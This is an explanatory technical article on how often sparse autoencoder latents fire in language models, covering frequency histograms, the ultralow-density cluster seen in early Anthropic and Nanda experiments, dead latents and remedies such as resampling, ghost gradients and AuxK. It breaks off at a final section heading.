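# How often sparse autoencoder latents fire in language models, and what their frequency distributions show

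## What does a latent's firing frequency measure?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model. For each token (a word or part of a word), it represents that activity with a few active units, called latents, from a dictionary of thousands or millions. Some latents have a meaning that a person can recognize. For example, one fires on Arabic script and another on DNA sequences. A latent's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it is active, and it varies widely between latents. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found a latent active on about 40% of tokens in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found latents in a much smaller model that fire about once in ten million tokens.

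Researchers plot these frequencies as a histogram and use it to judge whether training went well. Whether the histogram also shows how many common and rare features the model has depends on how much of its shape comes from the model and its text, and how much from training the dictionary. Some of the shape follows from arithmetic, regardless of the model.

### Why a model's features should be rare

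A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes an activation vector x, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers train most SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, and some on the outputs of individual sublayers.

A single entry of such a vector rarely corresponds to one concept. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction. A space of d dimensions holds at most d directions at right angles to one another, so some of the features' directions must overlap.

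When two overlapping features are active on the same token, each distorts the reading of the other. This seldom happens if both features are rare. Two independent features that are each active on 1% of tokens are both active on one token in 10,000, while two that are each active on half of all tokens are both active on a quarter of them.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed the trade-off in very small networks. In the notation of *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), such a network compresses M features f into a smaller number N of values, x = Wf, and then reconstructs the features as f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero. When the features were dense, the trained network gave the most important ones a dimension each and left out the rest. As the features became sparser, it packed more of them into the same space at nearly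 right angles. The ReLU removes the small errors that result, but it also shrinks the true values, as the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, state that without high sparsity, interference cancels whatever the network gains from superposition.

So the theory predicts rare features, but only loosely. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023), in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, formalise it as the claim that a typical activation vector needs only k features, with k much smaller than d, and they also expect most features to be active on relatively few inputs. Bricken and colleagues hypothesise that models contain features across a range of frequencies, and that the rarest are hardest to find because they appear least often in the training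 text. Neither account specifies the shape of the distribution, and a smooth hump, two humps or a power law would all be compatible with superposition.

### The autoencoder and its sparsity rules

An SAE of width m has an encoder matrix E with m rows, a decoder matrix D with m columns, and two learned offsets, a and b. It first computes one number per latent, the pre-activation z, and then applies an activation function σ that sets most of those numbers to zero:

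z = E(x − b) + a

f = σ(z)

The decoder rebuilds the original vector from the survivors:

x̂ = Df + b

Each column of D is the direction belonging to one latent, and fᵢ is the strength with which latent i fires. Training minimises a loss with two parts, the reconstruction error and a penalty S on activity, where the coefficient λ sets the exchange rate between them:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f)

The sparsity rule is the choice of σ and S. Four of them recur throughout the literature.

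- L1, the rule of Bricken and colleagues, uses the plain ReLU and penalises total strength: fᵢ = max(0, zᵢ) and S = Σᵢ fᵢ.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues brought to language models, keeps the k largest pre-activations of each token and needs no penalty: fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the k largest, otherwise 0.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applies the same idea to a batch of B tokens at once: fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ is among the B × k largest values in the batch, otherwise 0. One token may then use 80 latents and another only one.
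- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained with a penalty on the number of active latents, gives every latent its own threshold: fᵢ = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, otherwise 0, and S = the number of non-zero fᵢ.

Another rule, Gated, uses separate calculations for whether a latent fires and how strongly. In its usual form, its activation function is equivalent to JumpReLU, but it is trained with an L1 penalty.

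Unlike the other rules, L1 directly penalizes how strongly latents fire, and only indirectly how often. Bricken and colleagues therefore have to hold each column of D at length one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking every fᵢ and enlarging the columns to match, without stopping any latent from firing.

### From firings to a histogram

Bricken and colleagues define the density of a latent as the fraction of tokens on which its value is not zero. That is the firing frequency. Over a sample of n tokens,

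pᵢ = (number of tokens with fᵢ > 0) / n

A latent's firing frequency counts weak and strong activations equally. For example, the Arabic-script latent in *Towards Monosemanticity* fires on at most about 0.16% of training tokens, since Arabic script makes up 0.13% of those tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That frequency covers both the weakest activations, where only 25% of tokens are Arabic script, and activations above 5, where 98% are.

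Frequencies run from 0.4 down to 0.0000001, so on an ordinary axis nearly every latent would fall into the first bar. Histograms therefore put the logarithm of the frequency on the horizontal axis, where each step of equal width multiplies the frequency by the same factor. A latent that never fired has a frequency of zero, which has no logarithm, so it is missing from the plot unless the researcher assigns it a bar. The height of a bar shows how many latents it contains, not how often they fire. For example, 10,000 latents at 0.00001 form a tall bar, but together they fire only as often as one latent at 0.1, whose bar would be too short to see.

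### The frequencies add up to L0

Picture a table with a row for each latent and a column for each token, and a tick wherever a latent fires. Adding the ticks in a column gives the number of latents active on that token. The average of this over all tokens is L0, the standard measure of an SAE's sparsity. Adding the ticks along a row and dividing by n gives a latent's frequency. Both routes count the same ticks, so

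L0 = (1/n) Σₓ Σᵢ [fᵢ(x) > 0] = Σᵢ (1/n) Σₓ [fᵢ(x) > 0] = Σᵢ pᵢ

where the bracket is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it does not. The frequencies sum to L0, and their mean is L0/m.

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 small with 32 active latents per token and a width of 32,768. The mean firing frequency in such a dictionary is 32/32,768, or about 0.001, whatever model the SAE is trained on. To study reconstruction error, they also trained TopK SAEs with k = 32 on random Gaussian numbers, and the mean frequency there is also 32/m, where m is the width. Under TopK, the researcher sets the mean before training by choosing k and m. Under L1, the mean depends on the choice of λ, but it still equals the average number of active latents per token divided by m. Rajamanoharan and colleagues write the JumpReLU penalty as λ times a sum of step functions, one per latent. Its average over the text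 is λ times the sum of the firing frequencies, so the penalty is the same for every firing of every latent.

The mean frequency is higher than the frequency at which the histogram peaks. Gao and colleagues report that the logarithm of the frequency is roughly Gaussian. If its standard deviation were a factor of ten, the mean would be about 14 times the median, because the few latents that fire often dominate the sum. A mean of 0.001 would then go with a median near 0.00007. Dead latents count towards m but contribute no firings, so if half the dictionary is dead, the living half averages twice L0/m.

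The identity also means that at most L0/p latents can have a frequency of p or more. For *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 or 131,072 latents and k = 50. They aimed to keep "ultra-active" latents, those with a frequency above 0.1, below 2% of the dictionary. With 50 firings per token, there can be at most 500 such latents, which is 1.5% of the narrower dictionaries and 0.4% of the wider ones. These TopK SAEs therefore always meet the target, so meeting it is no evidence of good training. The L1 SAEs that He and colleagues trained for comparison could miss it, because their L0 was around 150, which raises the limit to 4.6%.

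### What the sample hides

Nobody observes a frequency directly. Researchers run the SAE over a finite sample of n tokens and count, and a rare latent may not fire in that sample at all. If firings are independent, a latent of frequency p stays silent through the whole sample with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ exp(−pn)

He and colleagues count a latent as inactive if it does not fire once over 100,000 tokens, and they found empirically that an inactive share of around 10% is satisfactory, perhaps more for larger dictionaries. A latent with a frequency of 0.00001 is expected to fire once in 100,000 tokens, but the chance that it never fires is exp(−1), or 37%, so many such latents would look dead while working normally. An inactive share of 10% could mean either that 10% of the dictionary is dead or that nothing is dead and 27% of the dictionary has a frequency of 0.00001. He and colleagues acknowledge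 the mixture, describing the inactive group as ultra-rare latents together with possible training failures. The check takes little compute and is a sensible early warning that a run has gone wrong, but it is a poor estimate of how many latents are dead. Over 50 million tokens, the size of their evaluation set, the same latent would be expected to fire 500 times and would not be mistaken for a dead one.

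Other teams wait far longer before they call a latent dead. Gao and colleagues require 10 million tokens without a firing. Bricken and colleagues require 12,500 training steps of 8,192 tokens each, or about 102 million tokens. The table gives the frequencies at which a live latent would be wrongly classified as dead under each check, assuming that firings are independent and the latent's frequency stays fixed.

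| Check | Silent tokens required | Frequency with a 37% chance of silence | Frequency with a 5% chance of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Bricken and colleagues | 102 million | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

The cut-offs for calling a latent dead differ by a factor of 1,000, so readers cannot compare percentages of dead latents across papers without knowing the token count each paper used.

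Frequency estimates are also unreliable for latents that fire only a few times. If a latent is expected to fire 10 times in a sample, the actual count will typically differ by about 3. In a sample of n tokens, the estimates can only be multiples of 1/n. The smallest multiples are far apart on a logarithmic axis, so a histogram with narrow bars has spikes near its left edge that are unrelated to the SAE. Gao and colleagues counted across 15 million tokens for their histogram, so the lowest nonzero frequency they could measure was about 7 × 10⁻⁸.

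All of this assumes independent tokens, and tokens in one document are anything but. A latent for Arabic script fires again and again in an Arabic document and hardly at all elsewhere. Suppose a latent fires c times, on average, in each document where it fires at all. What matters for detecting it is then whether the sample includes one of those documents, and the chance of missing it rises to roughly

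exp(−pn/c)

When a latent's firings come in bunches of c, the effective sample falls from n tokens to n/c. Llama Scope truncates documents to 1,024 tokens, so 100,000 tokens taken as whole documents could come from as few as 98 texts. A latent with a frequency of 0.0001 is expected to fire ten times in that sample. The chance of seeing no firings is 0.005% if they are independent, but 61% if they come in bunches of 20.

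Taking fewer tokens from each of more documents fixes this. Bricken and colleagues did something similar for their training data, sampling 250 tokens from each of 40 million contexts before shuffling. Shuffling alone does not fix the problem, because reordering the same tokens does not change the count.

### Other choices that move the histogram

A latent's firing frequency depends on the corpus as well as the latent. On the Pile, the public collection of text that Bricken and colleagues used, a perfect detector of Arabic script would have a frequency of 0.0013. On an English-only corpus, the same detector would look dead. Frequency can also depend on the length of the texts. When He and colleagues ran their SAEs on documents of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, L0 rose from 50 to 55. The sum of the latents' frequencies therefore rose by 10%, with every weight and threshold unchanged.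 L0 could vary because those SAEs use a threshold at test time. A strict TopK rule would have kept the total at 50, and only its distribution across latents could have changed.

Special tokens are less numerous but can produce a visible group of latents in the frequency distribution. Many pipelines put a beginning-of-text marker at the start of each sequence. Nothing precedes it, so the model computes the same activation vector for it every time, and an SAE responds with the same latents. Bussmann et al. used sequences of 128 tokens, so the marker is one token in 128. A TopK SAE with k = 32 must activate 32 latents on it, and each of those would have a frequency of at least about 0.008, three times the mean for a dictionary of 12,288. BatchTopK can activate fewer, and Bussmann et al. found a separate peak of tokens with very few active latents, which they attribute to the marker. He et al.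 excluded the beginning and end markers from training.

The last choice is what counts as firing. By convention, any value above zero counts, but this includes a lot of noise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give a toy example in which a latent's pre-activation is low but not always negative when its feature is absent, so a plain ReLU lets through some false firings that a threshold would remove. Deng and colleagues tested the convention on synthetic data with a known number of active features and found that the count of non-zero entries (L0) was too high. A measure that divides the total activity by the largest single value tracked the true number well up to about 20 active features. They decomposed their data with an iterative sparse-coding method, not an SAE, so the size of the error may not carry over. But L0 is the sum of the latents' firing frequencies, so anything that inflates L0 also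 inflates the frequencies.

TopK does not remove the problem. One of the most frequently active latents that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small responds to the first position in the text. Its value is between 14.6 and 14.8 there and much smaller at later positions, where the activation is apparently interference. First positions are only 1.6% of the sample, because each context has 64 tokens, but the latent fires on about 30% of tokens. With a cut-off at 14 instead of zero, its frequency would fall to about 1.6%, and it would no longer be at the far right of the histogram.

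TopK also makes each latent's firing depend on the other latents, since a latent can stay silent just because k others are stronger. To avoid this, He and colleagues replace this rule after training with a threshold set so that 50 latents fire on average, and Bussmann and colleagues similarly switch to a single global threshold. For the same weights and text, histograms counted under the training rule and under the threshold have roughly the same mean, because the threshold is set to give the same L0, but the frequency of any particular latent can differ between them.

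## What was the cluster of ultra-rare latents in early sparse autoencoders?

Many of the histograms that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023 have two humps. In a training run labelled A/16, one hump lies near a frequency of 10⁻⁵ and the other near 10⁻⁷, or one token in ten million. Bricken and colleagues called the rarer group the ultralow density cluster and the other the high density cluster, although its latents are rare too. Anecdotally, almost all of the latents in the high density cluster were interpretable, while almost none in the ultralow density cluster were.

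They had hoped that every latent would end training either meaningful or completely dead, but the ultralow latents are neither. In A/1, the dictionary of 4,096 latents they examined most closely, 168 latents never fired in 100 million tokens and another 292 fired less than once per million. They left both groups out of their further analyses, so their results on interpretability describe the other 3,636. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, Templeton, Batson and Henighan write that most latents in very wide dictionaries ended up in the cluster.

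Rarity alone is a weak explanation for why almost none of these latents made sense. A latent with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ fires about ten times in 100 million tokens, which gives an annotator little evidence. But ten examples would be enough to recognise something like Arabic script or DNA, and the same latent would have fired about 800 times over the 8 billion tokens of training. The latents' weights are better evidence of whether they were real but very rare features.

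In small preliminary experiments, firing frequency alone often separated the two clusters perfectly. In runs with many latents and a large L1 coefficient, the clusters' frequencies often overlapped, so Bricken and colleagues added two more measurements for each latent i: its encoder bias aᵢ and the dot product eᵢ · dᵢ of its encoder row and decoder column. A latent that fires with strength f adds f dᵢ to the reconstruction, and the dot product of its encoder row with that vector is f(eᵢ · dᵢ). If eᵢ · dᵢ is near 1, the latent therefore detects about as much of its direction as it adds, as one would expect if it represents something in the activation.

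On a plot of all three measurements, the high density cluster was clearly separate. The researchers concluded that the ultralow cluster was apparently an artifact of training the SAE and not a property of the transformer, though they had not found its source.

### Thousands of latents with one encoder direction

Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found a similar cluster in a different one-layer language model. Like Bricken and colleagues, he trained an L1 SAE on the neurons of the model's MLP, the sublayer that processes each token separately. The MLP had 2,048 neurons and the SAE had 16,384 latents. After 2 billion tokens, no latent was dead, but about 60% had a frequency below 10⁻⁴ and formed a separate hump. These rare latents contributed very little, since the SAE preserved 92% of the MLP's effect on the model's predictions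 with them and 91% without them.

The encoder rows of the ultra-rare latents nearly all pointed the same way, and 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the cluster's average (1 means parallel and 0 means perpendicular). Two random directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions typically score within about 0.02 of zero. The decoder columns had no such common direction, so thousands of latents detected almost the same thing but added different vectors to the output.

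Nanda found one input on which about 9,300 of the cluster's 9,800 latents (95%) fired at once. Bursts like this have little effect on average L0, because at a typical frequency of 0.00003 per latent, the whole cluster adds only about 0.3 to it.

He could not work out what the shared direction meant. The texts with the highest activations had no clear pattern, and the activation dropped after edits that seemed irrelevant to the meaning. The direction was not concentrated on a few neurons, and it was unrelated to the average activation or the activations' main axes of variation. He then trained a new SAE and forced its weights to stay perpendicular to the direction. It also formed a cluster of similar latents, but they pointed in a different direction.

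When Nanda trained a second SAE from another random seed, the average direction of its cluster had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the average direction of the first SAE's cluster. He took this as a sign that the direction reflects something true about the model, and that the cluster is not only an artifact of SAE training.

The two clusters sit at different frequencies. The latents in Nanda's cluster mostly ended training between 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, above even the *high* density hump near 10⁻⁵ in A/16. Bricken and colleagues put the typical frequencies of their latents between 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶, so many of their interpretable latents would have counted as ultra-rare under Nanda's cut-off of 10⁻⁴. Both clusters form a separate hump of meaningless latents, with a similar spread of encoder-decoder dot products. Part of the difference in frequency comes from Nanda's training procedure. Every 120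 million tokens he re-initialised all latents with a frequency below 10⁻⁵, which cleared out the far left of the histogram. He acknowledged that this could also prevent the SAE from learning features that really are that rare.

### Dying, but slowly

A commenter on Nanda's post suggested that the ultra-rare latents are useless latents that training has not yet fully deactivated. Whenever such a latent fires, it raises the loss by adding to the L1 penalty and disturbing the reconstruction, so training adjusts it to fire less. But the ReLU passes no gradient to a latent that is not firing, so this adjustment happens only when the latent fires.

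In a batch of B tokens, a latent of frequency p fires with a probability of about pB. Bricken and colleagues used batches of 8,192 tokens, so a latent with a frequency of 10⁻⁵ would fire about once every 12 training steps, and one at 10⁻⁷ about once every 1,200. Their optimiser, Adam, carries each adjustment into the next few steps, but the latent then stays unchanged until it fires again, so it dies more slowly as it becomes rarer.

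A simple model shows where this leads. Suppose each firing lowers a latent's frequency by a fixed proportion c, and let t be the number of training tokens so far. Then

dp/dt = −cp²

1/p = 1/p₀ + ct

where p₀ is the starting frequency. After long training ct is much larger than 1/p₀, and p is close to 1/(ct) whatever the starting frequency was. Useless latents would therefore bunch together in a hump, as they do in A/16, and moving that hump left by a factor of ten would take ten times as much training. A hump at 10⁻⁷ after 8 billion tokens corresponds to a c of about 0.1%. The real value is unknown and probably not constant. Still, the model shows how a distinct hump could form at one in ten million even if nothing in the text or the transformer occurs at that rate.

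Bricken and colleagues had already observed that longer training kills more of the cluster, which supports the hypothesis. The weights also support it. The reader pointed out that in the 2023 plot, the dot products between encoder rows and decoder columns are close to 1 for the high-density latents but spread widely on both sides of zero for the ultralow-density latents, whose biases are strongly negative. A latent that is being silenced would have a negative bias, and its decoder column would have no reason to match its encoder row. In Nanda's SAE, the dot products showed the same pattern, but the biases of the rare latents were not especially negative.

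The hypothesis would also explain the shared direction. A latent best avoids firing when its encoder row e and bias a keep e · x + a below zero for almost every activation x, which means they define a plane with nearly all the data on one side. All the dying latents are trained on the same data, so they could converge on the same plane. If the researcher rules out that plane, another may be nearly as good, which would account for the new cluster in the orthogonality experiment. The few activations on the other side of the plane need not have any meaning in common.

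Nanda's own training run fits this argument badly, though he found it persuasive. If training were only pushing the latents towards death, their frequencies should have fallen throughout. Instead, the cluster's frequencies began to rise after about 1.6 billion tokens. The latents crossed the threshold of 10⁻⁵, above which his re-initialisation no longer reset them, and kept firing more often until training stopped at 2 billion tokens.

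The run was an imperfect test, however. Nanda reset any latent with a frequency below 10⁻⁵ within 120 million tokens, so a long decline could not have shown up. Frequencies could also have risen without the latents becoming useful, because all latents share the input offset b. If b moves along the cluster's common direction, thousands of latents become more likely to fire at the same time. Nanda also reported a bug that allowed the lengths of the decoder columns to change, which lets latents escape part of the L1 penalty. As a better test, the reader proposed exempting a random subset of the rare latents from re-initialisation to see whether their frequencies keep falling. Nanda did not report a result.

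The agreement between seeds is easier to reconcile with slow death. Both SAEs were trained on activations from the same transformer, so any training process that depends on those activations in a consistent way would arrive at the same direction twice. The agreement rules out an accident of initialisation, but it isn't evidence that the transformer uses the direction or that the latents represent anything.

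### Where the shared direction comes from

In February 2024, Templeton, Batson and Henighan wrote in Anthropic's notes that they believed they had identified the direction. The ultralow latents have almost all of their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. Nearly all other latents have similar weight on those neurons, but also large weights elsewhere.

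Their explanation starts from the offset b. If neuron j is nearly constant, then the encoder's input from it, xⱼ − bⱼ, is nearly constant too, and it is generally not zero. When training lowers a latent's pre-activation z by a gradient step of size η, its bias a and its encoder weights eⱼ change by

Δa = −η

Δeⱼ = −η(xⱼ − bⱼ)

The second change differs from token to token for most neurons, but for the weakly active neurons it is nearly the same at every firing and for every latent. So the weights on these neurons build up in a common direction, where they have the same effect as a more negative bias. Meanwhile, a useless latent loses its weights on the other neurons, because those weights made it fire.

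This account fits most of what Nanda found. The offset b depends on the data, so different seeds should give the same direction, and nothing in the process favours a particular decoder column. Weakly active neurons contribute little to the average activation or the main axes of variation, so his checks against that average and those axes would have missed these neurons. The account could also explain why the biases in his cluster were not especially negative, since the weights could have kept the latents from firing instead.

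This explanation leaves some questions open. Nanda found that the direction was spread over many neurons, which seems to conflict with "a small number", although a few dozen out of 2,048 might fit both descriptions. Templeton, Batson and Henighan do not discuss the second cluster that formed when Nanda blocked the first direction. They say they confirmed some implications on larger models but give no measurements, and Anthropic asks readers in the preface to treat the notes like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

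*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) describes a related mechanism in more detail. It splits a latent's pre-activation into a constant part, e · μ, and a part that varies with the input, e · (x − μ), where e is the latent's encoder row and μ is the mean activation. If the mean is large compared with the variation, latents whose encoder rows point away from it are dead before training begins. Initialising b at the centre of the data prevents this.

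In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had already started b at the geometric median of the activations, the default that Simon and colleagues also recommend, and the cluster still formed. An offset at initialisation therefore cannot be the main cause. In both accounts, a constant input acts as a hidden bias, but in Anthropic's account the weights that give it this effect develop during training.

### Two peaks in the similarity between dictionaries

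Before the 2023 histograms appeared, Robert Huben (2023) had found two kinds of latents with a different method in *Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*. He studied six SAEs, with widths from 256 to 8,192, trained on a layer of 128 neurons in a very small transformer. For each latent in a narrower dictionary, he searched a wider one for the decoder column with the highest cosine similarity. The distribution of these similarities had peaks near 1 and near 0.3. A similarity near 1 means the wider dictionary contains almost the same latent.

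The lower peak is what unrelated vectors would produce. Huben generated dictionaries of random numbers and found that their scores had almost the same distribution as those of the learned latents that scored below 0.5. A rough calculation gives the same result. In 128 dimensions, the similarity between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/√128, or about 0.09. The highest of 8,192 such similarities is usually about 0.33, nearly four standard deviations above zero.

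In the dictionary of 256 latents, only seven scored below 0.5, but in the dictionary of 4,096, more than three quarters were in the low-scoring group. As dictionaries got wider, the number of latents that recurred in a wider dictionary increased, but the number that did not recur grew faster.

Bricken and colleagues suspected that the two humps in frequency might partly explain these two peaks. Nanda's results make the connection plausible. Huben's scores compare decoder columns, and Anthropic reports that the decoder columns of the ultra-rare latents are indistinguishable from random. Such latents would fall in the lower peak even if their encoder rows were all parallel. Completely dead latents would too, because their decoder columns receive no gradient under an L1 penalty and stay near their random starting points.

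Huben listed dead latents as one possible explanation, alongside noise and meaningful latents that the wider dictionary had missed, and said he had no evidence to choose between them. His data give some reason to doubt that the wider dictionaries missed many meaningful latents. Latents that scored low against one wider dictionary usually scored low against another, so both would have had to miss the same ones, which could happen if dictionaries tend to miss the same kinds of latents. Neither he nor Bricken and colleagues published a plot of each latent's similarity score against its firing frequency, which would show how far the low-scoring group and the ultralow cluster overlap.

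### What became of the cluster

The cluster depended on the set-up. When Nanda moved to a two-layer model and kept the other training settings, he got some completely dead latents but few ultra-rare ones, and one of the SAEs had no dead latents either. He had also switched from the MLP's neurons to its output, so either change could be responsible. An effect from the switch to the output would fit Anthropic's account, because each entry of the output mixes many neurons, which makes a group of entries less likely to stay almost constant.

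Researchers also addressed dead latents directly. Bricken and colleagues had already resampled them, giving them new weights during training. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) used ghost gradients, which send a training signal to dead latents, and a learning rate that starts low and rises.

Templeton, Batson and Henighan had blamed the L1 penalty for killing latents before they find a useful direction. The later TopK dictionaries of Gao and colleagues, trained without that penalty, have single-peaked histograms. Simon and colleagues also used TopK, and they trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried.

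Once the cluster had disappeared from most histograms, researchers had less reason to investigate its direction. Anthropic's 2024 explanation appears to be the only published one that specifically addresses that direction, and it remains largely untested. One direct test would be to train two L1 SAEs on the same neurons, one with the offset b and one without. If the explanation is right, useless latents should become rare in both, but their encoder rows should line up on the weakly active neurons only in the SAE that subtracts b.

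## Why do latents die, and what do the remedies do to the histogram?

An ultra-rare latent still fires occasionally, and training can adjust it when it does. A dead latent never gets that chance. In an L1 SAE, the gradient of the loss with respect to a latent's bias, on a single token, is

∂loss/∂aᵢ = [zᵢ > 0] × (λ − 2 dᵢ · (x − x̂))

where the bracket is again 1 for a firing latent and 0 otherwise. The gradient for the encoder row eᵢ is the same number times (x − b), and the gradient for the decoder column dᵢ is proportional to fᵢ. If zᵢ is below zero on every token, all of these are zero and the latent's weights stop changing. The language model stays fixed throughout, so new tokens bring the same kinds of activation as before. The latent will fire again only if the offset b, which all latents share, happens to move in the right direction.

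The second factor shows how latents get into this state. Stronger firing lowers the loss only if the reconstruction error x − x̂ has a component along dᵢ greater than λ/2. Otherwise the training step lowers aᵢ, and the latent fires on fewer tokens. Early in training, the decoder columns are random and few line up with the error, so a large λ pushes down almost every latent before it has learned anything. A high learning rate makes each step larger, so a few tokens can lower the bias so far that no token activates the latent. Bricken and colleagues also attribute dead latents to small batches, redundant data (such as too many tokens from the same text) and too many training steps, but don't report separate measurements of these effects.

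The starting weights matter too. Suppose one latent with a decoder column of length one fires with strength f while all the others are silent. Adding f dᵢ to the reconstruction changes the squared error by

f² − 2f dᵢ · (x − b)

If the encoder row starts equal to the decoder column and the encoder bias is zero, then f = dᵢ · (x − b) and the change in squared error is −f², so every firing reduces the error. If the two are unrelated random vectors, dᵢ · (x − b) is negative about as often as positive. The average change is then about +f², and training stops the latent from firing.

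In April 2024, Anthropic described a recipe that addresses all three causes. It initializes the encoder as a copy of the decoder, raises λ from zero over the first 5% of training, and lowers the learning rate to zero over the last 20%. At the end of training, fewer than 1% of latents were silent over 10 million samples.

Latents can also die without an L1 penalty, so Anthropic's view that the penalty kills them describes only one cause. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead latents in a TopK dictionary of 2 million latents on GPT-2 small when they took no countermeasures. With k = 32, only 32 latents receive a gradient on each token, so a latent that never ranks among the top 32 gets none, even if its pre-activation is positive. When Gao and colleagues treated both kinds of dictionary for dead latents, the L1 dictionaries had no more of them than the TopK ones.

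### Dead shares in wider dictionaries

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest published increase in the share of dead latents with width. The team trained three L1 SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. The table compares their results with those of two other teams. The counts of living latents are calculated from the widths and the shares of dead latents.

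| Dictionary | Width | Silent tokens required | Dead share | Living latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, A/1 | 4,096 | 100 million | 4% | 3,900 |
| Templeton and colleagues | 1 million | 10 million | 2% | 1 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 4 million | 10 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| Templeton and colleagues | 34 million | 10 million | 65% | 12 million |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-2 small, no countermeasures | 2 million | 10 million | up to 90% | 0.2 million |
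| Gao and colleagues, GPT-4 | 16 million | 10 million | 7% | 15 million |

The widest of the three Claude dictionaries has 32 times as many latents as the narrowest, but only about 11 times as many living ones. Templeton and colleagues used the April recipe, which Anthropic had said worked without problems up to widths in the single-digit millions. With 4 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, more than a third were dead. The change of language model could be partly responsible, so the table does not isolate the effect of width.

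All of these figures date from 2023 and 2024. The TopK SAEs of Simon and colleagues (2026) had no dead latents, so training no longer has to produce a large share of dead latents.

Part of the increase could also come from counting rare latents as dead. All three Claude dictionaries had an L0 below 300, so the mean frequency was at most 0.0003 in the narrowest and at most 0.00001 in the widest, but the test for dead latents always used 10 million tokens. If no latent were dead, L0 were 300, and the base-10 logarithm of the frequency were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, about 1% of the latents in the narrowest dictionary would still have been silent in the test, along with 4% in the middle one and 18% in the widest. The reported shares were 2%, 35% and 65%. On these assumptions, rarity could account for a good part of the first figure but only a small part of the other two.

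### How researchers revive dead latents

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which gives a dead latent new weights based on an input that the SAE reconstructs badly:

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of a million-step run, list the latents that have not fired in the last 12,500 steps.
2. Compute the loss on 819,200 random inputs.
3. For each dead latent, draw one input with a probability proportional to the square of its loss, so that an input with twice the loss is four times as likely.
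4. Scale this input to length one and use it as the latent's decoder column.
5. Use the same direction for the encoder row, at a fifth of the average length of the living latents' rows, and set the bias to zero.
6. Reset the optimiser's record of past gradients for these weights.

The short encoder row makes the resampled latent fire weakly at first, so it disturbs the rest of the SAE less. Even so, resampling caused sudden spikes in the loss, and doing it too often made training diverge. The last round of resampling came only a tenth of the way through training, so latents that died later stayed dead.

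In January 2024, Anthropic proposed ghost gradients, which act at every step:

1. Reconstruct the input as usual and compute the residual r = x − x̂.
2. Run the latents that have been silent for 2 million tokens on their own, with exp(zᵢ) in place of max(0, zᵢ).
3. Scale their combined output to half the length of r.
4. Measure the squared error between this output and r, rescale it to the size of the ordinary reconstruction loss, and add it to the total.

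The exponential is always positive and always rising, so even a silent latent receives a gradient. With ghost gradients, Anthropic's SAEs had very few dead latents and often none, but the method roughly doubled the compute needed for training. In February, Anthropic reported that a bug had applied ghost gradients to every latent at the start of training, and that fixing it made the training loss worse. Ghost gradients helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference on larger ones. By March, Anthropic had found that other changes to its training made several earlier improvements redundant, and its April recipe used neither resampling nor ghost gradients.

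Gao and colleagues use a similar but cheaper auxiliary loss called AuxK:

1. Compute the residual r = x − x̂.
2. Among the latents that have been silent for 10 million tokens, take the ones with the largest pre-activations, typically 512 of them.
3. Reconstruct the residual from these alone: r̂ = Σ zᵢ dᵢ.
4. Add α‖r − r̂‖² to the loss, typically with α = 1/32.

AuxK reuses the encoder's pre-activations, so it adds only about 10% to the computation. In experiments with 2 million latents on GPT-2 small, the number of dead latents spiked early and then generally fell when Gao and colleagues used AuxK, initialised the encoder from the decoder, or did both. They ran out of compute before their dictionary of 16 million latents converged, so its proportion of dead latents, 7%, might have fallen further.

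A 2025 note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research series, does without a list of dead latents. For a JumpReLU SAE, it adds a small penalty for every latent that does not fire:

λₚ Σᵢ max(0, θᵢ − zᵢ) ‖dᵢ‖

Each silent latent then gets a slight upward push on every token, however long it has been silent. The note describes this as extremely helpful against dead latents.

### How the remedies change the histogram

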